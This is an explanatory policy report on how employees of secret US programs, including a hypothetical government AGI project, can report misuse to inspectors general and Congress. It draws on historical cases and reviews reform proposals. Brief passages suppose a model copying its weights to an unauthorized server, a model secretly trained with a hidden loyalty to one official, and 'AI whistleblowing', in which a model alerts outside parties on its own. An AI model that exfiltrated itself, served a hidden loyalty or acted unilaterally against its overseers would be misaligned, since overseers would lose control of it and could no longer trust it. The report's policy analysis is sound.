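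### The 1998 procedure, day by day

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees and contractors a way to take classified evidence to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The original act contained no protection against reprisals, and Congress did not add any until 2014.

The complaint must involve an "urgent concern". PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of the law as of April 2026, lists three kinds, which have little to do with time pressure. The broadest is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. The matter must concern national security and not be "a difference of opinion concerning public policy". Another is making a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence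 activity, or willfully withholding such a fact. The third is a reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

Suppose an engineer at an NSA contractor learns that officials are using her project's model to read Americans' messages without the required warrants. On March 1 she files a written complaint with the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community and confirms that she intends to tell Congress. The inspector general has until March 14 to decide whether the complaint appears credible, then sends it with that finding to the director of national intelligence. The director has about a week from receiving it to forward it to both intelligence committees, and may add comments. The inspector general must tell her about each step within three days.

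The 14 days begin when she confirms her intention. Until a change in December 2024, they began when the inspector general received the complaint, as an older version of the U.S. Code shows. ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives the old rule, so someone who relied on it could wait for the 14 days to end when they had never begun.

She could also use the Pentagon's inspector general. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* shows that the NSA's own inspector general can accept the complaint on the Pentagon's behalf and has seven days to pass it on. The finding then goes to the agency head. An agency head with a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the director of national intelligence and, for a Pentagon agency, the secretary of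 defense. But agency heads judge for themselves whether they have a conflict, so an NSA director who had ordered the illegal searches would see the complaint before deciding.

A whistleblower can contact the congressional intelligence committees directly if the inspector general doesn't find her complaint credible or doesn't pass it on accurately. She must first give the director, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of her plan. Then she must get the director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely, and follow them. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and no court can review a delay.

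If the inspector general finds the complaint credible and the director refuses to forward it, the law doesn't give the complainant the right to take it to the committees herself. She can still tell a member of either committee, or the committee's staff, that she has filed a complaint and when. She can't describe it, but a determined member could then ask the director what happened to it.

The director can also stop the inspector general from investigating if the director decides that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must explain the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. This is a real check because Congress would learn that the director had blocked an investigation, but the director could be involved in the misuse being investigated.

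Some of the rules would make it easier to report flaws hidden by compartments, as those in the 2001 surveillance program were. Officials can't deny an inspector general access to records merely because they are classified or compartmented. Since 2024, giving an inspector general information that one wasn't authorized to see has not counted as an unauthorized disclosure, provided the person follows the security procedures. An engineer who accidentally opened another compartment's file could therefore report its contents, though she could still be punished for taking a copy home.

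The inspector general must normally keep her name confidential. In a compartment of twelve people, the details of the complaint might identify her anyway.

The president alone can remove the inspector general, but must give the intelligence committees detailed reasons 30 days beforehand. A similar notice rule covers most other inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to order reinstatement.

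### Who decides what is urgent

In 2019 an intelligence employee complained that the president had pressed a foreign leader, in a phone call, to help him win reelection. The inspector general found the complaint credible and considered it an urgent concern. In *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the acting director of national intelligence did not have to forward the complaint. The office reasoned that the president is not part of the intelligence community and that the call was diplomacy, not an intelligence activity. It advised referring possible crimes of this kind to the Justice Department instead.

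According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, one of the uncertainties that Congress later tried to settle was who has the final say on what counts as an urgent concern. In March 2022, Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide this. That December, it also removed the requirement that the reported activity fall under the director of national intelligence.

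These changes would make it harder for a director to overrule an inspector general, but the definition still contains the words "intelligence activity", so a future inspector general could voluntarily adopt the Justice Department's narrow reading. The law for other agencies' inspectors general is also confusing, because Congress was recodifying it at the same time. Its main text still has the old definition and omits the inspectors general's sole authority. A separate provision carries over the 2022 changes, but an employee would have to find it in the notes.

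### The dispute over direct access to Congress

The director's role in the 1998 procedure reflects a constitutional disagreement. Early that year the Senate passed a bill telling the president to inform employees that they could take classified evidence of wrongdoing to the appropriate committees without approval. The Clinton administration objected, and its Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for national security secrets, so Congress can't give subordinate officials a right to disclose them without authorization. The office also argued that an employee might not understand the harm a disclosure would do, or might know only some of the facts. It mentioned these concerns again in its 2019 opinion but didn't rely on them.

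Congress answered in the findings of the 1998 act, which described it as a coequal branch with its own "need to know" about wrongdoing in the executive branch and stated that "no basis in law exists" for requiring prior authorization. Its supporters could also cite a 1912 law that protects federal employees' right to give information to Congress. Congress kept its constitutional claim but accepted most of the administration's practical demands. Under the procedure it enacted, an employee can go directly to the committees only after informing the director and obtaining instructions.

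In *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989), the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Congress had intruded on the president's authority by restricting the government's secrecy agreements. A trial judge had ruled that it had and struck down the law. The justices threw out that ruling and told the lower court to try to decide the case without settling the constitutional issue.

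The executive's argument is most persuasive when an employee has misunderstood a lawful program, because a reviewer with wider access could correct the mistake while protecting a real secret. The argument is much weaker if the reviewer works for the person under suspicion. Congress's argument also has a practical difficulty, because the committees would need members or staff who could understand the evidence about an AI model. This is a reason to improve the committees' expertise, but it does not give the executive constitutional power to keep them uninformed.

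Whether a classified report to Congress must follow the 1998 procedure is unsettled, so the lists of permitted recipients can mislead employees. The intelligence personnel law lists members of the intelligence committees, but it protects only a "lawful disclosure". If an employee reasonably relied on that list and phoned a member to describe a classified program, the executive could argue that her disclosure was unlawful because she had not followed the 1998 procedure, and punish her. Forethought puts whistleblowers' access to Congress among its priorities for government AI.

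### A model built for one official

Suppose an engineer finds training examples that secretly teach a model to protect one official's interests. If the NSA is training the model to analyze intelligence, this would very probably be an urgent concern, because the secret training would be a serious abuse in the operation of an intelligence activity and hard to defend as a difference of opinion about policy. If officials had told the intelligence committees that the model had no hidden loyalties, that false statement could be a separate urgent concern.

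The 1998 procedure could still apply if the official worked at the White House. The Justice Department's 2019 opinion excluded an outsider's misconduct if it was unconnected with an intelligence activity. Here an intelligence agency would be training the model, so the connection would exist even if the official who benefited worked elsewhere. If the Commerce Department trained the same model for civilian purposes, however, there might be no intelligence activity, in which case the procedure would not apply.

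An openly declared preference is harder to report. In Forethought's example of military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, officials could say they were following a chain-of-command policy. An engineer would do better to report a particular illegal order, or a contract term that the training violated, than to argue that the policy was dangerous.

Contractors' employees could also report an "abuse of authority", which the laws that cover them define as an "arbitrary and capricious" use of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or with successful performance of the contract. Secretly training a model to serve a politician should meet that definition. But agency leaders describe their agency's mission, and they might call protecting that politician a security requirement.

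She might also not know whether the strange behavior she found came from a planted loyalty or a flaw in the data. The reasonable-belief standard helps, because she wouldn't have to prove that the loyalty was planted. The Energy Department's requirement for direct and specific evidence would be much harder to meet.

### An uncertain catastrophe

Several of these laws protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this will reliably cover warnings about advanced AI, because experts disagree about how serious the risks are and when they might arise.

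In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court explained how to decide whether a disclosure reveals a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Teresa Chambers had lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur, and how serious it would be. Speculative dangers are less likely to qualify than harm that is likely soon. Chambers eventually won her job back.

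An engineer who warns that "superintelligence might kill everyone" is describing an enormous harm without a particular cause or date. She would have a much better claim to protection if she instead reported that the current model copied its weights to an unauthorized server in three of 20 tests, and that managers plan to connect it to the internet on Friday. That danger is specific and imminent, even though experts could still disagree about whether the model would cause a catastrophe.

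Many important warnings will fall between these examples. Suppose good evidence suggests a 1 percent chance that a model will cause a million deaths. That is an expected 10,000 deaths, which most people would consider a substantial danger. The court's test doesn't include this calculation, and a judge might focus on the 99 percent chance that nothing happens. The severity of the harm counts in the whistleblower's favor, but she can't know in advance how much weight it will get.

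The urgent concern test may be more flexible at an intelligence agency, since a serious "deficiency" in the operation of an intelligence activity could include a model that its operators can't reliably control. Managers might respond that the acceptable level of risk is a policy question. A broken safety rule would be easier to report under either test. If the contract required a safety evaluation and managers skipped it, an employee could report the violation without first persuading anyone that the model was likely to cause a disaster.

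She might prefer to raise this sort of technical disagreement through an internal dissent channel, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Office of Special Counsel has said it is "untested" whether whistleblower laws protect people who use one.

### California's law and the federal bill

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with power over the problem. The report must concern a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who is punished for a protected report can sue.

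A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing certain things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Reading protesters' messages or writing propaganda would normally fall far outside this definition. The protection is also limited to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data engineer who discovered a problem by accident might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

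SB 53 would apply only partly if the government classified the work. A company that takes a federal contract remains a developer, and its employees could still use the act for their unclassified work. An employee could also take classified evidence to a federal inspector general authorized to receive it, and then argue that SB 53 protected her from her employer. The California attorney general would normally not be authorized to see that evidence, and a state law can't override federal secrecy rules.

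SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An illegal government use of the model could still count if it threatened enough people, but the employee might first have to show that it was illegal. If the government took over a lab and employed its researchers, they would have to rely on federal law. The act also faces political opposition, since President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

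Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The legislation would protect AI workers nationwide who told their managers, federal officials or Congress about a violation of federal law involving AI, or about a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology. It would also protect workers who reported a developer's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Because the danger must be substantial and specific, the problem of uncertain risks would remain unsolved. Workers could complain to the Labor Department, then sue if the department took too long. The bill will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

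If it became law, it would help most at a private lab whose work was unclassified, including one that had received a DPA order without a contract. It would be much less useful inside a secret project, because protecting employees from their employer doesn't authorize a member of Congress or a Labor Department investigator to receive classified evidence. An engineer there would still need to go through an inspector general, the 1998 procedure or the Energy Department's route to deliver the evidence lawfully.

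## How dissent and reporting have worked in secret programs

People inside secret American programs have tried several of these channels, and a few of their attempts are well documented. The documented cases are not a fair sample, because a complaint that an inspector general settles quietly seldom becomes public, while a botched one can end up in court or in the newspapers. An engineer therefore can't use them to judge how likely her own report is to succeed, but she can get some idea of where it might stall and what she might risk by making it.

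### The Chicago scientists in 1945

The scientists who petitioned the president about the atomic bomb worked at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, and some had already objected once. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* argued against dropping the bomb on a city without demonstrating it first. A seven-member committee that included Franck, Hughes and Leo Szilard wrote the report, which also warned of a nuclear arms race.

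They wanted Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to read the report, but the Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain that he ever did. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, recounts that a panel of senior scientists disagreed with the report and doubted that any technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. On June 21 the committee advising Stimson on the bomb sided with the panel. Qualified people had considered and rejected the proposal within ten days, but its authors felt ignored. One of them, Eugene Rabinowitch, later recalled "a kind of soundproof wall" between the laboratory and Washington.

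Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures at the laboratory, but Szilard didn't submit it, and softened the text to win more support. He and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated July 17, 1945. It objected to atomic attacks at least until the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

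Szilard gave the petition to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, and the United States dropped the first bomb on August 6.

The petition might well have failed even if Truman had read it, since his advisers had already rejected a similar argument. But Groves, whose project it challenged, could delay it until it was too late by keeping it on his desk. No rule required him to forward it by a certain date, and the signers had no way to find out where it was.

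Groves also sought damaging information about Szilard, writing to Winston Churchill's science adviser on July 4, while the first version of the petition was circulating, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents. Szilard never faced charges. After the war, the Army kept the petition classified, so he could not publish it, even though it was an argument about policy and contained no instructions for making a bomb.

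### The complaint about Trailblazer

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, helped expose waste in a secret contract and was later prosecuted under the Espionage Act. The contract was for Trailblazer, a system for sorting the huge volume of digital communications that the agency intercepted. Some NSA engineers had built a cheaper prototype, ThinThread, which they thought was better and did more to protect Americans' privacy.

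Three of those former officials, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in September 2002, together with Diane Roark, a staff member of the House Intelligence Committee. The Cato Institute describes the complaint in a court brief. Drake, who was still at the NSA, did not formally sign it, as Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration’s War on Leaks* (2011) notes, but he gave the auditors evidence.

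Together, these people knew the technology, the contract and the agency's internal arguments, so compartments were not the obstacle. The Department of Defense Inspector General's audit took 27 months. The resulting report, *Audit of the Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), raised major concerns about Trailblazer, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). The NSA's own inspector general had already found overpayment and "inadequate management and oversight" of the contractors in a 2003 report, according to The Vindicator's *Report criticizes project's oversight*.

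These findings support the complaint about waste much better than they support the complainants' larger claim that ThinThread could have prevented the September 11 attacks. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, said he had rejected ThinThread because lawyers feared that it wouldn't work on a global scale and would collect too much data about Americans. He dismissed the critics as disgruntled employees. The NSA gave up on Trailblazer in 2006, and the public saw no part of the audit until 2011.

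By then Drake had also gone to the press. He told The Washington Times (2011) that he had tried internal channels first and then shared only unclassified information with a Baltimore Sun reporter. In 2007 FBI agents searched his home and those of the four complainants, looking for the source of a New York Times story about the surveillance program begun in 2001. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with ten crimes, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. In 2011 they dropped all ten charges in exchange for his guilty plea to a misdemeanor, misusing a government computer. He received a year's probation and community service, but his intelligence career was over.

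It is hard to separate the consequences Drake faced for his complaint from those he faced for talking to a reporter. If he had gone only to the inspector general, he might have avoided the leak investigation. But POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* states that most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with his help for the audit. His lawful reporting had therefore produced much of the evidence against him. The auditors had promised in their hotline notice to fully protect every caller's identity, but John Crane, a former senior official in their office, later alleged that colleagues had given Drake's name to prosecutors.

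Drake also filed a reprisal claim, which the same inspector general's office rejected. *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (Common Dreams, 2015), a press release, criticized the investigators for examining only five months of a ten-year history. This is his supporters' account, but it points to a real conflict of interest, because the office was judging events its own staff had taken part in.

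### The call with Ukraine

The CIA employee who filed the 2019 complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president had not heard the call, but White House officials had described it to them. The employee first raised the matter through the CIA's top lawyer, who told the White House, so the people under suspicion learned of the concern before Congress did. WGBH's *How the White House and the DOJ Learned About the Whistleblower* (2019) reports that Justice Department officials were already discussing the complaint made through the CIA when they heard about a second one.

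The complainant had submitted that second complaint on August 12 to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Atkinson assigned two lawyers and an investigator to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He was told to be independent, and Trump fired him for it* (2021). On August 26, the last day the law allowed, he found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Atkinson had noticed some signs of political bias in the complainant, according to the Office of Legal Counsel, but didn't think they made the allegations less believable.

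Maguire withheld the complaint, relying on the Justice Department's opinion that it was not an "urgent concern". On September 9 the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) wrote to the leaders of the House committee. Atkinson did not reveal the complaint's contents, but he told them that it was credible and that the director was withholding it, so the committee knew what to ask for. Lawmakers received a redacted copy on September 25, after the House had opened an impeachment inquiry, and the committee published it the next day.

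The complaint took 44 days to reach Congress, though the law allows 21. It got there because the inspector general was willing to contradict the director, and because the opposing party controlled the House and wanted to pursue it. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. Six years later, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked the Justice Department to investigate the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it (Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment*). She did not name a law that anyone had broken. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the referral appeared to be retaliation. No charges have been reported.

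In ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), Gabbard objects that Atkinson interviewed only four people, none with firsthand knowledge, and never asked for the record of the call. She adds that the complainant had contacted Democratic committee staff beforehand and didn't tell the investigators. That last point is a fair criticism of the complainant's candor. The others are weaker, because Atkinson had two weeks and had to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible. The White House record of the call, published in September 2019, confirmed that Trump had asked Ukraine's president to look into Joe Biden.

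The complainant's lawyer, Mark Zaid, also faced consequences when the administration revoked his security clearance. In December 2025 a judge called the revocation "retribution" and ordered the clearance restored (Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025)). The government appealed (ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*). To discuss the classified details of her complaint, an engineer on a secret AGI project would need a lawyer with a clearance, and few lawyers will take such cases if they can lose their clearance for it.

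### The complaint about Gabbard

Zaid also represents someone who used the same procedure in 2025 to complain about Gabbard's office. The complaint alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons.

Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026) gives the complainant's version of events. The complainant first submitted a single page in April 2025 and left out compartmented details because it wasn't clear who would see them. The inspector general's investigators then asked for the secret evidence, and the complainant completed the filing on May 21.

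On June 4 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she couldn't tell whether they were credible. Two days later the complainant asked for instructions on how to approach the intelligence committees securely. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still couldn't assess the second. The complainant's lawyers say nobody told them about the revised finding for almost eight months.

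The revision didn't remove the complainant's right to go to Congress, and the inspector general's office asked Gabbard's office for the instructions at least monthly, but none came. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reports that in December Gabbard told Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, that she had been unaware of the issue. The Independent reports that officials also blamed the complaint's complicated classification, staff turnover and a government shutdown. These could explain some weeks of the eight-month delay, but hardly all of it.

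On February 2, 2026, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the complaint existed. Within about a day, the "Gang of Eight" could read a redacted copy. These are the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The timing suggests that publicity helped them get access, although Fox's letter to the committees is dated the same day as the article.

| Step | Ukraine call | Complaint about Gabbard |
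|---|---|---|
| Complaint filed | August 12, 2019 | May 21, 2025 |
| Inspector general's finding | Credible | First allegation not credible, second unclear |
| Director's deadline | Seven days to forward it | None for giving instructions |
| First lawmakers see it | September 25, 2019 | February 2 or 3, 2026 |
| Time taken | 44 days | About eight and a half months |

Those eight lawmakers still could not see the intelligence report itself. On February 13, Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, which protects certain communications within the executive branch. The New Republic, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, says the report concerned a conversation between two foreigners about Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. In a February 24 letter, released by Sen. Mark Warner's office as *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower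 Complaint* (2026), two senior Democrats called the privilege claim unprecedented and asked who had made it. The complainant still had no instructions at that point. Gabbard left office in June, according to Bolt's *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (2026).

Congress created the direct route for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible, so doubts about this complaint don't justify blocking it. It may have had little merit. Johnson, a career official, rejected half of it. Republicans who read it dismissed it, according to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*, and Gabbard's office told Nextgov/FCW that all her actions were lawful (*Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*, 2026). Fox wrote that he would not have considered the matter urgent, though CBS News points out that he used to work for Gabbard.

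The complainant apparently followed every step and still couldn't speak to the committees. When the complainant's lawyers set their own deadline, Gabbard's general counsel warned that they or their client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material in a briefing (Newsday). An engineer who reported a model secretly trained to serve a senior official could likewise have a legal right to inform Congress but no safe way to use it.

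Unclassified reports are much easier to deliver than classified ones. Jill Fields, a former FBI intelligence supervisor in Los Angeles, wrote to two senators in October 2026 that Justice Department and White House officials had ordered investigations of people solely for protesting against immigration enforcement. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) says she had raised this internally and was forced out by reprisals. These are her lawyers' allegations, and the outcome is unknown. But she sent the senators a detailed account directly, without having to wait for an official to tell her how to contact them.

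### Inspectors general who can be replaced

Each of the three modern complaints depended on an inspector general, whom the president can dismiss. Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general in January 2025, and eight of them sued, including Robert Storch of the Pentagon. The Pentagon inspector general's office would receive many of the complaints about a Pentagon AGI project.

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had dismissed the inspectors general unlawfully. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them all again a month later. The notice rule therefore gives Congress time to object and a record of the president's reasons, but it doesn't prevent the president from dismissing an inspector general.

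A complaint can survive a change of inspector general. Fox disagreed with Johnson's finding of an urgent concern but treated it as binding, and he kept asking for the instructions. But Whistleblower Aid cites a Washington Post report that Gabbard had placed one of her advisers in the inspector general's office on May 9, 2025, after the complainant's first page but before the full filing. Her press secretary said the adviser was there as part of a transition team and had found political bias among the staff. No public evidence shows that he was involved in this complaint, but a cautious employee might hesitate to send evidence about a director to an office where the director's adviser works.

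### How often reporting succeeds

The urgent-concern procedure has probably worked better than its two famous cases suggest. In his 2019 letter, Atkinson wrote that his office had sometimes received complaints that did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, and that the director had sent each of them to the intelligence committees anyway. He did not say how many there were. Those employees reached Congress lawfully, and their complaints drew little public attention.

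The available figures on reprisals are much worse. In 2018 the Daily Beast described an unfinished review, by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, of 190 claims of reprisal against whistleblowers at six agencies. The agencies had decided in the employee's favor once, and that case took 742 days. Some of the other 189 claims were still open, and some may have been unfounded, since agencies sometimes discipline a whistleblower for good reasons. But if only one claim in ten had been valid, the agencies should have upheld about 19. That they upheld only one suggests they were poor judges of their own conduct.

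The review couldn't count people who stayed silent because they expected to lose, or problems that managers corrected as soon as someone mentioned them. Those quick corrections may be the most common kind of success.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private labs also punish staff over the handling of sensitive information, but the dispute can be public. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

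The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that the company's statements about the dismissals might discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

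Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Still, the researchers could identify themselves, respond to the company in public and look for work at a rival lab. On a classified project, they might have lost their clearances as well as their jobs, and even defending themselves by describing the conversation with METR could have been a crime.

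## What the proposals offer staff who want to report misuse

In the modern government cases, a lot depended on whether the person handling a complaint answered to the people accused in it. Plans for a government-led AGI project rarely specify who that person would answer to. Several aim to protect staff who speak up, but they focus mostly on researchers warning the leaders about an unsafe model. They seldom explain where a researcher should report a leader who is misusing a safe one.

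The 2024 call for an AGI program, which appears in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations*, offers her nothing.

### Aschenbrenner's chain of command

Aschenbrenner doesn't propose a reporting procedure in *Situational Awareness* either. He relies on a "sane chain of command" and on the government's existing checks, such as officers who refuse illegal orders. He argues that these checks have lasted for centuries, whereas the AI labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days.

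Some recent evidence supports him. In its 2026 list of policy ideas, Forethought notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during a 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe. But soldiers can only refuse an illegal order if they recognize it as one, and an engineer who sees only one compartment of the project may not. Her refusal also wouldn't alert anyone outside the project.

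Aschenbrenner mostly discusses insiders as a threat. He complains that lab employees are not vetted and could "go rogue unnoticed". The constant monitoring he wants would make theft easier to detect, but it could also show the project's leaders which employees had contacted an inspector general.

### Gladstone's duty to report

Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for strong protections for researchers who contradict their own managers when they tell the project's leaders whether current methods could control a superintelligent system. Gladstone's investigators had been hearing from lab whistleblowers for years. Many lab insiders had told them that executives wouldn't act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release it.

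A former senior intelligence executive suggested an ombudsman for AI control. Gladstone thinks this should be at least one full-time technical expert who reports directly to the project's leaders and has some authority over development and deployment across the whole project. This would work well if the leaders wanted the truth but middle managers were filtering it. If a leader had ordered the misuse, warnings from both the researcher and the ombudsman would go to the person responsible.

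Gladstone also wants the project's overseers to talk to technical researchers "directly and constantly", which could be more useful against misuse. It proposes this because dozens of people in government and the labs complained to its investigators that companies control what officials learn, in some cases by using their policy teams as a "smokescreen". Overseers who spoke to engineers every week might hear about a strange request before anyone filed a complaint. An engineer who talked to them wouldn't attract attention, because her colleagues would be doing the same. Gladstone wants explicit whistleblower protections and "a duty to report" as well.

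Whether a duty to report protects staff depends on who employs the overseers. Gladstone proposes that the project answer to elected representatives, but that could mean Congress, the president or both. It also leaves open who would check the chain of command for corruption, and how to stop leaders from corrupting the process for removing people. Until these questions are settled, a duty to report could make an engineer's position worse. If the only lawful recipient worked for the official she suspected, she would have to either break the rule or alert him. If the recipient were independent, the duty would protect her, because she could truthfully say she had to report.

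Gladstone names no whistleblower statute, but one of its recommendations would affect which law applied. It expects that the Energy Department would have to oversee a national project because of its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and security. Staff on the department's defense activities already have a fairly direct route to Congress for classified evidence, though Gladstone didn't choose the department for that reason. That route wouldn't cover everyone on the project, because Gladstone also wants support from the NSA and CIA, whose staff would have to use the slower intelligence procedure.

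Gladstone's funding plan might weaken Congress's response to a complaint. Gladstone recommends "no-year" money, which an agency can keep after the fiscal year ends, and acknowledges that Congress gives up some control over the budget by granting it. Lawmakers who learned of misuse would then have fewer chances to threaten to withhold the project's funding.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's changes to the law

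Hastings-Woodhouse is the only author to name the whistleblower laws she would change. She proposes a dissent channel for technical disputes and suggests that Congress amend the Whistleblower Protection Act to cover people who use the channel. She would make the same change for contractors in the 2013 defense authorization act, which created the protections that many researchers on a contractor-run project would rely on.

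She also mentions a proposal to loosen the "substantial and specific danger" test so that an employee would need only a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. This wording would give much more protection to an engineer with good evidence of a 1 percent chance of a million deaths. It might also protect someone who simply thinks the project should stop, since that person could reasonably believe that any bad publicity would help. Both would still need an authorized recipient for classified evidence.

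The looser test would make little difference to most reports of misuse, because both laws already cover illegality and abuse of authority. The recipients Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, including the project's board, are a bigger problem. She wants Congress to give the board binding powers, but to limit them as far as possible to technical safety so that the board doesn't become too powerful. Its members could reasonably say that a complaint about illegal surveillance was outside their remit.

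Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as outside the scope of her plan, but she wants officials to prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize control. They could plan for an emergency shutdown or military intervention. She doesn't describe how an employee who discovered such a plot would alert the people who had to intervene.

Her most useful idea for reporting misuse is a special inspector general, which she proposes mainly for technical audits. Congress could create one for the project, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. The office could take complaints from staff and report to Congress, though the president could probably dismiss its head. She also expects the Government Accountability Office to have some role in auditing the project. That office works for Congress, the president can't dismiss its head, and contractors' employees can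 already report to it under whistleblower protection laws.

### Forethought's outside recipients

The coup report by Forethought's Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considers the possibility that a project's leaders are the danger. It recommends sharing information about the project's models, and how people use them, with many of its employees, executive officials, outside experts and legislators from every major party. Whistleblower protections are a "failsafe" in case this openness doesn't work, and should include secure reporting channels and a ban on retaliation. Legislative committees and courts would oversee a centralized project, ideally together with allied countries. The legislature might also have to approve hiring or removing the project's top leaders.

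If a project is corrupt, these overseers are much better than its own leaders. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't specify which overseer should receive an employee's report, or which law would permit it.

The proposals suggest that military research should ideally involve enough people that whistleblowers "would reliably notice and alert outsiders" about a coup. Suppose each person who sees evidence of a plot has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 23 percent if five people see it (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 92 percent if 50 people do. A leader could lower that chance considerably by choosing those 50 for their loyalty, and the small teams that secrecy favors would lower it further.

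AI systems may eventually do most of the work, leaving few people to notice misuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose "AI whistleblowing", in which a model alerts independent parties if someone asks it to help with a coup. This might catch a plot that no employee could see. But a leader who controlled the model's training could remove the behavior. The researchers also admit that some steps toward a coup look like ordinary legal activities such as lobbying. A false alarm could send secrets to people who shouldn't have them.

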